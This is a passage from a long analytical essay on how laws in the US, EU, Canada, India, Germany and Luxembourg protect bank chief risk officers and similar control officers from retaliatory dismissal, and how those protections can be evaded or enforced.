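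The employee has two years to sue, and a court can order the bank to reinstate the employee and pay compensation. The protection applies only to employees who have spoken to the authorities, so a CRO who lost the job after warning only the board has no claim under this section. A CRO who had also warned examiners may have one, which means that regular meetings with the supervisor can improve a CRO's legal position. As worded, the section protects employees of the insured bank and does not mention its holding company, where many CROs of large groups work.

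Section 1831j also has no clause that cancels confidentiality agreements. US courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting wrongdoing to the government, but the officer has to risk speaking before a court has ruled. The neighbouring section lets banking agencies pay rewards of up to $100,000 to people whose information leads to certain fines or forfeitures. That amount is unlikely to tempt a CRO who stands to lose a large severance payment.

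EU law protects former officers more fully. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), commonly called the Whistleblower Directive, covers banking and applies to people who have already left. They can report to the authorities without first complaining inside the bank. They are not liable for breaking a duty of confidentiality if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. Article 24 prevents any agreement from waiving these rights, so a settlement cannot lawfully stop an officer from telling the supervisor about a breach. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders a report.

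Under the directive, conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules is a breach even if it is lawful. Since EU law requires banks to manage their risks soundly, a CRO could argue that reckless lending is a breach. A CRO with a mere difference of opinion would still have a weak case.

If an officer shows that he or she reported a breach and suffered harm, the bank has to prove that it had good reasons for its treatment of the officer. Harm can include a bad reference or blacklisting in the industry, so the rule is important to a CRO looking for another job in banking.

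Under Article 12, a person who reports orally can also ask to meet the authority in person within a reasonable time. If the authority keeps minutes, it must let the person check and correct them. In effect, a departing officer with a breach to report can demand an exit interview, which the Basel Committee leaves to the supervisor's discretion. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

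| Law | Who may receive the information | Subject | Effect on a confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | Possible violations of securities law | Nobody may use it to impede the communication |
| 12 USC 1831j | Federal banking agencies and the Attorney General | Possible violations of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and similar conduct | No provision |
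| EU Whistleblower Directive | Competent authorities, and the public under stricter conditions | Breaches of EU law in specified fields, including banking | It cannot waive the right to report |

All three laws leave the decision to speak with the officer, who can remain silent without breaking any of them.

### Canada's departing actuaries have to explain themselves

Canadian insurance law does not give a departing actuary that choice. Every insurer must have an actuary, who estimates how much money it needs to meet its promises to policyholders. If the estimate is too low, the insurer looks more profitable than it is, so its managers may want a more optimistic actuary.

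The directors of a Canadian insurer can revoke its actuary's appointment. But section 363 of Canada's *Insurance Companies Act* (1991) requires an actuary who resigns or is removed to send a written statement to the directors and to the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, who supervises insurers. An actuary who resigned must set out the circumstances and reasons, while one who was removed must give their own opinion of why the directors removed them. Because the duty covers resignations, an insurer cannot avoid the statement by persuading the actuary to resign.

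Section 364 also bars a successor from accepting the post before requesting and receiving the former actuary's statement. If the former actuary does not reply within fifteen days of the request, the successor may accept without it. An appointment that ignores these steps is void, so the insurer also has a reason to make sure the new actuary asks. The Government of Canada applies the same rule to insurers' external auditors.

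The successor therefore learns about any dispute before taking the job, and can turn the job down or accept only if the insurer changes its approach. This makes it harder for a chief executive to replace a critic with someone unaware of the criticism. A new actuary who reads that the last one left over inadequate reserves, and then approves the same reserves, will also find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

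The actuary has a similar duty while still in post. Under section 369, an actuary who finds a problem that needs correcting and could seriously harm the insurer's finances must report it in writing to the chief executive and the finance director, with a copy to the directors. If the actuary thinks the insurer is not taking suitable action, the actuary must send the report to the Superintendent and tell the directors. Managers can therefore predict when a problem will go to the supervisor, and they get a chance to fix it first. This partly answers the worry about trust, since an actuary who reports them is following the law rather than choosing to inform on them.

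Section 370 protects actuaries from civil claims for damages over statements they make in good faith under either duty. Without it, an actuary could have to choose between breaking the law by staying silent and risking a lawsuit from the insurer by speaking.

The statement goes to the directors and the supervisor, whereas a British auditor's statement can also reach shareholders and the public register. A confidential statement can be franker and is less likely to alarm customers, but it achieves little if the Superintendent does not act on it. The fifteen-day exception stops an unresponsive former actuary from blocking the appointment indefinitely, but its weakness is that the successor can start without knowing why the post fell vacant. The former actuary must still provide a statement under section 363.

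A bank supervisor could copy most of this for CROs, including the requirement that the successor ask. Enforcing it might be harder, because actuaries have professional standards and disciplinary procedures, and one who signs a misleading statement risks losing a qualification. CROs come from many backgrounds and need no professional licence, so the supervisor would have to penalise evasive statements itself, perhaps by counting them against a CRO who later seeks approval for a senior post at another bank.

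## Fixed terms, long notice periods and dismissal only for cause

Canada's actuaries have to explain themselves after they lose the post. Other rules set a fixed term, a long notice period or a short list of permitted grounds for dismissal. These are meant to keep an officer in the post, or at least on the payroll, for long enough that giving a warning is less risky. India and Germany have such rules for some bank officers, and many European companies have to follow similar ones for their data protection officers.

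### What job security does to the decision

A simple inequality can illustrate the choice facing an officer with an unwelcome warning to give. The officer speaks up if

*v* > *p* × *L*

Here *v* is the value the officer places on speaking up, *p* is the chance that doing so leads to dismissal, and *L* is the loss that dismissal would bring. Things like professional pride and the wish not to share the blame for a later loss count towards *v*. Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for real CROs, so the figures below are only examples.

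Suppose a CRO earns €300,000 a year, or €25,000 a month, and would give up €60,000 to have a warning about property loans on record. If dismissed, the CRO would need 18 months to find another job at the same pay.

Suppose first that the chief executive can end the contract at a month's notice, and that the CRO sees a 30 percent chance of being dismissed after giving a warning. The bank would pay for the notice month, so the CRO would lose 17 months' pay, or €425,000. The expected cost of speaking is 0.3 × €425,000 = €127,500. That is about twice what the warning is worth to the CRO, so the CRO keeps quiet.

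Suppose the same CRO instead has three years left on a term that the bank can end early only for serious misconduct. The chief executive would have to find or invent misconduct, so the chance of dismissal might fall to 5 percent. The loss from dismissal would rise slightly, to €450,000, because a bank that dismisses someone for misconduct pays no notice. But the expected cost of speaking would be only €22,500, so the CRO would speak. Even if the damage to the CRO's reputation doubled the loss, the expected cost would be €45,000, still less than the warning is worth.

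| Contract | Chance of dismissal | Loss | Expected cost of speaking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month's notice | 30% | €425,000 | €127,500 | Keeps quiet |
| Three years left, dismissal only for serious misconduct | 5% | €450,000 | €22,500 | Speaks |
| Three years left, but the board may end the term for any reason at a month's notice | 20% | €425,000 | €85,000 | Keeps quiet |
| Twelve months' notice | 30% | €150,000 | €45,000 | Speaks |

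A long notice period reduces what an officer loses if dismissed, so it can change what the officer decides to do even if it makes dismissal no less likely. A fixed term protects the officer much less than its name suggests if the board can end it early for any reason and the bank does not have to pay for the remaining years.

An officer with a mortgage may fear a small chance of ruin more than the inequality implies. The inequality also leaves out exclusion from meetings, which does not count as dismissal but which the internal auditors in Rittenberg's survey reported far more often than demotion. Job security does not raise *v*, so an officer who thinks the board will ignore a warning may keep quiet even in a very safe job. It also protects an officer who gives a mistaken or spiteful warning as much as one who gives a good one.

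### India joins a term to a vote and a report

In 2017 the Reserve Bank of India found that banks were following "diverse practices" on CROs and told them all to appoint the CRO for a fixed term. The version for state-owned banks is now paragraph 32 of the governance directions that the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued in November 2025. The board must approve the CRO's appointment and any transfer or removal before the term ends. The bank must report an early transfer or removal to the Reserve Bank's supervision department, and a listed bank must also tell the stock exchanges about any change of CRO. In 2019 the Reserve Bank of India set similar terms for CROs at non-bank lenders with assets above 50 billion rupees, roughly $700 million at the time.

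Paragraph 32 sets no minimum term and lists no grounds for removal. A board could appoint a CRO for one year, or for five years and end the term in the second because it wanted somebody else. The CRO's legal protection is therefore little more than the requirement of a board vote. The fixed term does set an end date, however, and the bank has to report any departure before it. Without a term, a bank could more easily describe the change as routine.

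The rule's coverage of transfers matters a great deal in India's state-owned banks, where senior officers commonly move between posts every few years. Without it, a chief executive could remove an inconvenient CRO without appearing to dismiss them, by sending them to run a region on the same pay.

India's chief compliance officers have more secure tenure. The Reserve Bank of India's *Compliance functions in banks and Role of Chief Compliance Officer (CCO)* (2020) introduced a minimum term of three years. A bank may transfer or remove the officer sooner "only in exceptional circumstances with the explicit prior approval of the Board", and only after a "well-defined and transparent" internal procedure. The bank must also tell the Reserve Bank beforehand and give detailed reasons. On 31 July 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (2026) replaced its existing compliance instructions for commercial banks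 but kept all of these terms.

The directions do not define "exceptional circumstances", and the board that wants to remove the officer decides whether they exist. Still, the requirement lets the supervisor ask the board what the circumstances were. Wanting a fresh approach would not qualify, though it would be an adequate reason for removing a CRO.

The reverse would make more sense. Disputes with a CRO are usually about matters of judgement, so a chief executive can more easily pass them off as poor performance.

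A three-year term can also end well before the officer retires. Under the current directions, a chief compliance officer can be at most 55 on appointment, unless he or she already works in compliance. Officers of state-owned banks generally retire at 60. Someone appointed at 53 would finish the term at 56 and need another posting, probably from the managers whose conduct he or she had been checking.

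The Reserve Bank may soon align the rules for these posts. In June 2026 it invited comments on a draft amendment to its governance directions (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). Under the draft, CROs, chief compliance officers and heads of internal audit would all "ordinarily" have a term of at least three years, and the board would have to approve any early transfer or removal. The Reserve Bank proposed to bring the amendment into force on 1 January 2027, but no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

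The draft would clearly improve the rules for CROs by adding the minimum term that paragraph 32 lacks. A bank would also have to report a CRO's exit, with reasons, within five working days. The draft would weaken the rules for chief compliance officers, because the word "ordinarily" allows shorter terms and the test of exceptional circumstances is dropped. The Reserve Bank repeated that test in its compliance directions seven weeks after publishing the draft, so it is unclear which approach will last.

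One provision of the draft could help CROs more than the fixed term does. If a manager wanted to take a risk against the CRO's advice, and too little had been done to reduce it, the decision would pass to the next higher level of authority. The bank would have to report every such case to the board or its risk committee. A CRO's objection would then be an ordinary step in approving a loan rather than an act of defiance, which should lower the chance of dismissal in the inequality.

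### Germany protects the salary more than the post

MaComp is a circular on compliance in securities business from BaFin, the German financial supervisor. Its 2018 edition recommends that a firm appoint its compliance officer for at least 24 months. It also describes a twelve-month notice period, binding on the employer, as a suitable way to strengthen the officer's position. A firm that ignores these recommendations may face questions from BaFin, but they are not conditions of a valid dismissal, so the officer cannot rely on them to keep the job.

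With twelve months' notice, as the last row of the table shows, the chief executive can still dismiss the officer on any day, subject to ordinary employment law. The officer is paid for a year while looking for work, and the firm has to pay two people for one job during that time. That cost is small for a large bank, and a chief executive who badly wants someone gone will accept it.

German law gives stronger protection to the money-laundering officer, who runs a firm's controls against money laundering and reports suspicious transactions. Under section 7 of the Money Laundering Act, the employer may terminate this officer's employment only if it has grounds for dismissal without notice. German courts accept such grounds only if the facts are so serious that the employer cannot reasonably be expected to wait until the notice period ends. Theft would normally qualify, but a poor relationship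 with the chief executive normally would not. The employer must also act within two weeks of learning the facts. The officer's deputy has the same protection.

However, the section protects the employment contract, not the post. An employer can withdraw the appointment as money-laundering officer without grounds for instant dismissal. It must tell the supervisor beforehand, and the protection against dismissal continues for a year after the appointment ends. The Act also bars the employer from putting the officer at a disadvantage for doing the job. This may make a retaliatory withdrawal unlawful, but somebody would have to prove the motive. An officer who speaks up therefore risks being moved to a less important role for a year on full pay, which is much less serious than unemployment but still removes a critic from the post.

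A German CRO who sits on the management board of a stock corporation is closer to having real tenure. The supervisory board appoints management board members for up to five years and can remove them early only for good cause, such as a gross breach of duty or inability to manage. A vote of no confidence by the shareholders' meeting also counts as good cause, unless the shareholders acted for obviously arbitrary reasons. A bank's sole owner can therefore create good cause on its own by passing such a vote. A CRO employed one level below the management board has no such term and can be removed from the post without good cause, with only ordinary employment protection and whatever the contract provides.

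### How far the law can go for data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the handling of personal data and monitors whether the organisation obeys the law. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not tell the officer how to carry out those tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing" them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

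A rule against dismissing an officer because of their advice bans only that motive. The employer may still dismiss the officer for other reasons, such as being late every day or the closure of the department. An employer who objects to the officer's advice will therefore look for another reason, and the officer has to show that it is a pretext.

In the cases that reached the EU Court of Justice, German law allowed an employer to dismiss a data protection officer it was legally required to appoint only for just cause, whatever the employer's motive, so the officer did not have to prove retaliation. Employers argued that a national law could not add so much protection to an EU regulation.

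In *Leistritz* (C-534/20), decided in June 2022, the Court held that a member state may require just cause for dismissing a data protection officer even if the dismissal has nothing to do with the officer's tasks. It reasoned that the GDPR protects the officer's independence in the role but does not regulate the employment of data protection officers in general, which leaves room for stricter national law. The case concerned a lawyer whom a German company hired in January 2018 to lead its legal team and appointed data protection officer two weeks later. The company terminated the contract that July because it was outsourcing both kinds of work. The lawyer had worked there for less than six months, too short a time to qualify for Germany's general protection against unfair dismissal, so the case depended on the special rule for data protection officers. After the Court's ruling, the German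 Federal Labour Court found the dismissal void.

The ruling allows a member state to make dismissal difficult, but not in a way that undermines the aims of the GDPR. National protection would do so if it kept in place an officer who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or did not carry out the tasks properly.

*X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21), decided in February 2023, concerned the officer's post, not the employment contract. The officer also chaired the works council, which represents employees, and the company removed the officer from the post because a regional data protection authority saw a conflict between the two roles. The Court again allowed a national requirement of just cause, on the same condition. It added that officers have a conflict of interest if their other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because they would then be checking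 their own decisions. The Federal Labour Court later held that the two roles were incompatible and upheld the removal.

The officer in *Leistritz* kept the job because outsourcing was not a good enough reason for dismissal, while a conflict of interest was enough to remove the officer in *X-FAB Dresden*. Neither court had to decide whether the company had been trying to silence anybody. That is the practical attraction of a just-cause rule, since judges can examine a stated reason much more easily than a hidden one.

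Neither ruling directly concerns banks. But EU banking law also requires a bank to act if a key officer proves unsuitable, so a country that wanted to give CROs the same protection would probably have to make a similar exception for unsuitable officers. The grounds for dismissal would also be harder to write for CROs. The law sets out a data protection officer's duties, and a court can check whether the officer performed them. A court would struggle to tell whether a CRO who opposed a profitable loan was prudent or bad at judging loans.

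### Central bank governors and the terms they were promised

No study appears to have measured how fixed terms affect CROs. The best evidence on a comparable post concerns central bank governors, who also have to say no to powerful people with shorter time horizons. Their legal terms of office and departure dates are public.

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on 16 features, including the governor's term and the grounds for dismissal. To measure independence in practice, they also counted how often governors changed between 1950 and 1989. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation.

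Central bank governors could serve much less than their legal term. Argentina's had a four-year term, but by custom they offered to resign when a new government or even a new finance minister took office, and they lasted about 13 months on average. The legal term did not stop governments from replacing them early, probably without anyone breaking the law.

Later research weakened the evidence for a link with inflation. In *Does Central Bank Independence Really Matter?* (2000), Jakob de Haan and Willem Kooi examined governor turnover in 82 developing countries during the 1980s and found a relationship with inflation only when they included countries with very high inflation. A few extreme cases, in which almost everything about government was unstable, may account for much of the earlier result.

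High inflation may also lead to dismissals, rather than the other way around. In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and de Haan studied governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to lose the post, as did political instability. A government may dismiss a governor after prices have soared to punish failure or to find someone to blame, so the dismissal didn't necessarily cause the inflation.

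The same exercise would run into this problem with banks. Banks that lose money replace their CROs, so high turnover and heavy losses would go together even if no chief executive had ever fired a CRO to silence criticism. Long service is also hard to interpret. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti pointed out that a central bank governor who does whatever the government wants may stay for many years, and a compliant CRO may do the same.

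The finding about central bank governors that best applies to CROs is that the term an officer actually serves can differ greatly from the term on paper. It should apply even more to CROs, since a bank can arrange a departure in private while a governor's makes the news. The results on inflation apply poorly, because a governor controls a policy with a measurable outcome, whereas a CRO mostly advises and a bank's losses depend on many other people. A governor also faces a government that can change the law, which no chief executive can do. A supervisor could easily use the same method by comparing every CRO's promised term with the time he or she actually stayed.

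### What secure tenure costs

The obvious drawback of these protections is that they make a weak officer hard to remove. Evidence from a bank also suggests that people respond to job security. In *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (2005), Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn followed 858 new white-collar employees of a large Italian bank, who gained protection against dismissal after twelve weeks. Absences rose once the protection began, especially among men. These were junior staff, and a CRO is unlikely to respond in the same way. With a senior officer, the problem would more likely be that the officer stops learning or avoids difficult work, which attendance records would not show.

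A rule that allowed dismissal only for serious misconduct would not have let Silicon Valley Bank dismiss its CRO for being underqualified. Adding incapacity to the permitted grounds would help, but the rule would need to cover both a CRO who was never competent and one whose bank has outgrown them. The bank could also buy out the remaining term, for a sum that might be trivial compared with the losses at stake.

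Strict grounds for dismissal can also delay action against someone suspected of serious wrongdoing. EU law lets a member state dismiss its central bank governor only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct, and the governor can appeal to the Court of Justice. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority barred the country's governor from his duties during a bribery investigation. A year later the Court annulled the ban because Latvia had not given it sufficient evidence of serious misconduct. The Court did not decide whether he was guilty. A bank with a for-cause rule would want at least a clear right to suspend a CRO under similar suspicion on full pay, because the Latvian case shows that such a rule may also restrict suspension.

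Near the end of a fixed term, a CRO who wants a second term is in much the same position as the CRO on a month's notice in the example. If giving a warning carries a 30 percent chance of losing the post, the expected cost of giving it is again about €127,500, whatever protection the contract gave earlier. Non-renewal needs no grounds and may not count as a removal.

Judges facing re-election behave much as this reasoning predicts. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied more than 22,000 criminal sentences from Pennsylvania in the 1990s and found that judges became significantly more punitive as their next election approached, presumably because they expected voters to punish leniency more than severity. These judges were professionals with long terms and a duty of impartiality, yet their decisions still shifted towards what they presumably thought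 voters wanted. The comparison with risk officers and internal auditors is imperfect, since voters are not a chief executive and the judges were passing sentences, not giving warnings.

Longer terms reduce the share of time that an officer spends under pressure to win renewal. If that pressure lasts for a year, it takes up a third of a three-year term but only a sixth of a six-year one. A single non-renewable term removes it altogether. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve eight years and cannot be reappointed. A mid-career CRO on a single term may still face similar pressure, though, because they will need a job afterwards, possibly at another bank under a chief executive who knows their current one.

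Terms of that length raise the opposite worry, that the officer grows too close to the managers. After eight years, a CRO has worked with the heads of lending and trading for a long time. He or she has also approved, or failed to oppose, most of the loans on the books, so warning about them means admitting some fault. At private banks, the Reserve Bank of India limits non-executive directors to eight years and most chief executives to 15 before they must take a break of at least three years. Its draft would set a minimum term for CROs, but no maximum.

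The evidence that long service weakens a checker is less clear than the argument. *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings* (2003), by James Myers, Linda Myers and Thomas Omer, found that US companies that had kept the same external auditor for longer tended to report better-quality earnings. Auditors may need years to understand a complicated client, and a new CRO at a large bank probably needs at least one year before his or her objections carry much weight. If the term is three years and the officer is under pressure to win renewal in the last, that leaves about a year in which he or she both knows the bank well and has little reason to please the chief executive.

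## Ways around the rules, and what happens when they are broken

A board vote or a fixed term protects a CRO only from the kinds of removal that the rule covers. A chief executive can often get an officer to leave, or strip the post of its influence, without dismissing anyone. A bank may also ignore the procedure. The consequences then depend on whether the law treats the dismissal as void or only as a matter between the bank and its supervisor.

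### Eight routes that avoid a dismissal

The easiest way around a rule on removal is to pressure the officer to resign. The chief executive might tell the CRO that the directors have lost confidence in them, and offer a good reference in return for a resignation by Friday. Employment law gives some protection. British law, for instance, treats a resignation as a dismissal if the employer's serious breach of contract drove the employee to resign. But the officer has to bring the claim and may wait many months for a hearing, and a bank supervisor doesn't have to count such a resignation as a "removal" under banking rules.

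A paid settlement costs more but is safer for the bank, because the officer normally gives up the right to sue in return for the money. It also lets the bank say that it removed nobody. Silicon Valley Bank's parent parted with its CRO by agreement.

A bank can also remove an officer from the post without dismissing them. It might transfer the CRO to run a region. Or it might merge risk management and compliance under a new chief control officer, appoint someone else to that job, and tell the CRO that the old post no longer exists. Banks also reorganise for good reasons, so an outsider will struggle to tell when a reorganisation is a pretext.

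A CRO can also lose influence while keeping the title. If the CRO has to report to the finance director instead of the chief executive and the board, or loses a third of the risk staff, a rule about departures does not apply because the CRO is still in the post.

An officer's fixed term might not be renewed. After any departure, the chief executive can leave the post empty and put a deputy in charge. An acting head who hopes for the permanent job has good reason to go along with the chief executive, who can also replace them without formally removing a CRO.

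A determined chief executive will probably combine several of these methods. For example, a bank might make the CRO report to the finance director in January and cut ten of the 40 risk staff in March, and the CRO might then resign for "personal reasons" in September. Only the resignation is a departure, and it is officially voluntary.

The table shows how the plain wording of five provisions on removal or departure applies to each route. "Approval" means the board has to agree, and "notice" means the bank has to tell its supervisor.

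| Route | Basel, CRO | Basel, head of audit (10.88) | EU, Article 76(6) | India, CRO of a state-owned bank | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation under pressure | Nothing | Notice | Nothing | Stock exchanges only, if listed | Notice |
| Paid settlement | Nothing | Notice | Unclear | Stock exchanges only, if listed | Notice, with the agreement |
| Internal transfer | Approval, disclosure and a discussion with the supervisor | Notice | Approval | Approval and notice | Approval and notice |
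| Reorganisation that abolishes the post | Approval, disclosure and a discussion with the supervisor | Notice | Approval | Approval and notice | Approval and notice |
| Lower reporting line | Approval | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Long vacancy with an acting head | Unclear | Notice of the departure, but no time limit | Nothing | Unclear | Bank must say if and when it will fill the post |
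| Non-renewal | Unclear | Notice | Unclear | Stock exchanges only, if listed | Unclear |
| Cuts to staff or budget | Approval of the budget | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the five requires a board vote on a resignation. A vote would achieve little, since directors can't make an officer stay. Notice to the supervisor and an early interview with the officer are better suited to resignations.

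Together, the Basel Committee's two paragraphs at least partly address every route in the table. But a country that applied both paragraphs to both officers would still have no limit on how long a post could stay vacant.

The unclear entries mostly depend on how broadly a supervisor or court would interpret "removed". If a bank drafts a settlement, sets the deadline and tells the CRO that the alternative is dismissal, there is a good argument that it has removed the CRO and needed the board's approval. The argument is weaker if the CRO asked for the deal. The two agreements may be worded the same way, so the answer would depend on e-mails and on what the CRO is willing to say.

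India's rule is strong on transfers and weak on resignations, a gap that the Reserve Bank's draft amendment would narrow.

### Luxembourg's definition of departure

Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, avoids much of the argument about what counts as a removal by listing the kinds of departure its rules cover. Its *Prudential procedure for the appointment of members of the management body* (2022) defines a departure as "resignation, dismissal, mutually agreed termination of the employment contract or internal transfer". The definition covers a bank's CRO, head of compliance and head of internal audit, and at significant banks also the finance director.

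If an officer resigns or agrees to leave, the bank must notify the supervisor without undue delay, pass on all the reasons the officer gave, and attach any resignation letter or termination agreement. The agreement is perhaps more useful than the reasons, because the supervisor can see how much the bank paid and what the officer promised not to discuss. Bahrain's 2025 rule also covers resignations but does not require the bank to give reasons.

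When a bank dismisses the officer or transfers them internally, it must inform the supervisor immediately and give a detailed justification, including every argument that influenced the decision and every argument it put to the officer. A bank therefore takes a risk if it tells the officer that the job has changed but tells the supervisor that the officer was incompetent. The supervisor can also ask for the dismissal letter. The supervisory side of the board must have decided on the dismissal or transfer beforehand, or agreed to it in writing, and the bank must attach the document that shows this.

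The bank must also state whether and when it intends to replace the officer. The CSSF sets no maximum length for a vacancy, but officials can follow up when the bank's stated date passes.

Some gaps remain. Because a dismissal needs a board vote and a resignation does not, the bank has a reason to seek a resignation. An officer who needs a reference may write a bland letter, and the bank will still have passed on all the stated reasons. The list does not mention the expiry of a fixed term. It also defines an internal transfer as a change of function "within an institution", so moving a CRO from a Luxembourg subsidiary to the parent bank in another country might count as an agreed termination and avoid the vote. This could matter in Luxembourg, where many banks are foreign-owned.

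The definition is in a supervisor's procedure, not a statute. Luxembourg previously relied on guidance for the suitability and governance of heads of control functions, but has now put stricter requirements into its banking law, according to Mondaq's *Law of 5 May 2026 transposing CRD VI in Luxembourg*. The procedure seems to still apply, since the CSSF's *Legal requirements and authorisation procedures for credit institutions* still listed it among the principal rules in July 2026.

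### Void, or only an offence

A chief executive who dismisses the CRO without asking the board breaches Article 76(6) of the EU directive, but the article does not settle whether the dismissal takes effect. The Luxembourg procedure does not settle this either. The CSSF may reject a notification that lacks the required documents, but that does not reinstate the CRO. Whether the dismissal takes effect depends on national employment and company law, so the answer may differ between member states.

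Legislators can specify whether a removal that breaks the rules is valid. German law makes the dismissal of an ordinary employee void if the employer did not first hear the works council. Canada's insurance law voids the appointment of a new actuary who has not asked for the predecessor's statement. The predecessor's removal still stands, but it is harder for the insurer to benefit from it.

Without such words, a dismissed CRO might argue that the chief executive had no authority to sign the dismissal letter. This argument is strongest if the bank's articles reserve the decision for the board. In many legal systems, however, a board can later ratify what an executive did without authority. Ratification should not satisfy a rule that requires prior approval, but the directors could approve a fresh dismissal at their next meeting, leaving the CRO with only a few weeks' extra pay.

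Treating the dismissal as void causes the bank problems beyond the salary. The old CRO still legally holds the post while someone else does the work, so it may be uncertain who can approve a large loan or sign a report to the supervisor. This is a reason to decide such cases within days. It is also the main reason to treat the breach as a supervisory offence instead, which penalises the bank but leaves the successor's position secure.

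But a penalty for the bank doesn't help the officer, and it depends on officials noticing the breach and thinking it worth pursuing. In the United States, the OCC could demand a plan from a bank that skipped the vote on its chief risk executive, but the bank would probably just promise to follow the procedure next time. A court can reinstate a bank employee under US whistleblower law, but only if the employee had already given information to the authorities.

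Shareholders pay when a bank is fined, so a penalty that the chief executive pays personally should be a stronger deterrent. In a related case in 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a senior recruit. Staley kept his job, and the case did not concern the removal of a control officer. Supervisors deal with many governance failures through private letters, lower ratings and higher capital requirements, so published fines are a poor guide to how often they act.

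### The inspectors general dismissed in January 2025

A US court recently considered what happens when someone ignores a notice rule, though the case involved public officials called inspectors general. They audit and investigate federal agencies from the inside, much as a head of internal audit does in a bank, and report to both the agency's head and Congress.

The President may remove an inspector general for any reason, but must give both houses of Congress written notice at least 30 days beforehand, with a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) traces the notice period to a 2008 law and the duty to give detailed reasons to a 2022 law.

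Congress also addressed ways around the rule. The President must give the same notice before transferring an inspector general to another position or location. In most cases the President must give 15 days' notice before putting one on leave, and cannot put one on leave during the 30-day notice period without finding that the person poses a threat. When an inspector general leaves, the office's "first assistant" takes over by default. The President can choose someone else, but only from an inspector general's office and after 30 days' notice with reasons. The acting head must report to Congress within 15 days on the work in progress. No bank rule discussed so far covers the period around a removal this closely.

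Earlier presidents had mostly followed the procedure. Barack Obama notified Congress of one removal in 2009, Donald Trump of two in 2020 and Joe Biden of one in 2024. Only Biden's notice came under the statute's 2022 wording, and it gave Congress more information than the earlier notices, including details of a misconduct investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley still considered it inadequate, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some members of Congress objected each time, but the statute does not let them vote on a removal.

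On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they received a two-sentence e-mail that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Four days after the dismissals, Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the President for the reasons Congress had not been given. CBS News reported that they had received no reply by the time the court ruled that September.

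Eight of the dismissed officials sued in February, asking for reinstatement and back pay. While they waited, the President nominated successors for several of the posts, and the Senate confirmed one.

On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that the President had broken the law in firing the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). An injunction requires irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later make good. The judge reasoned that the officials had lost a 30-day notice period, and that the President could send the notice, wait a month and lawfully remove them again. The failure was "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". She found the arguments for reinstatement compelling but considered herself bound by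 earlier cases (FEDmanager, *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*).

The ruling did not finally decide the officials' claims. The government argued that the limits on removal were unconstitutional, and the judge put that question and back pay on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress could not require the President to have cause to remove the commission's members, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. A duty to give notice restricts the President less than a requirement of cause, so the decision does not obviously settle the inspectors general's case. In July the judge told both sides to prepare to ask for judgment without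 a trial. By then, almost 18 months after the dismissals, the officials had not been reinstated or awarded any money.

An analysis in Lawfare (2025), written days after the dismissals, concluded that the notice requirement was probably unconstitutional but that the limits on replacements were valid. It described those limits as the more effective part of the 2022 law, because they make it hard to fill the vacant offices with loyalists. But they did not stop the President from also replacing the acting heads of three offices by September 2025, as Government Executive reported. One was the acting inspector general at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation.

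### What a bank rule could take from the case

The comparison between bank officers and inspectors general is limited. A chief executive has no constitutional power to dismiss a CRO, so a bank could not use the government's main defence. Congress also has no routine way to penalise a President who fails to send a notice, whereas a supervisor can inspect a bank more closely, fine it or question whether its chief executive is fit for the post. Few chief executives would openly defy a supervisor with those powers, so a bank is more likely to comply late or give inadequate reasons.

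The judge's reasoning about remedies carries over better. If the bank's only breach is failing to give notice, and it can cure that by giving notice and dismissing the officer again, a court has little reason to reinstate the officer. US courts are also reluctant to make private employers reinstate senior managers. Compensation would be small too. For the CRO on €300,000 in the earlier example, 30 days' salary is about €25,000, which a bank would readily pay to avoid a month of questions.

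The 30-day notice was hard to enforce partly because the dismissed officials had to sue, and they could claim only their own losses. The notice exists mainly so that Congress can see what a removal would do to investigations in progress, and most of the harm from skipping it fell on that oversight. A rule requiring notice to a bank supervisor would also mainly protect oversight, so the supervisor should enforce it, with penalties that do not depend on what the officer lost.

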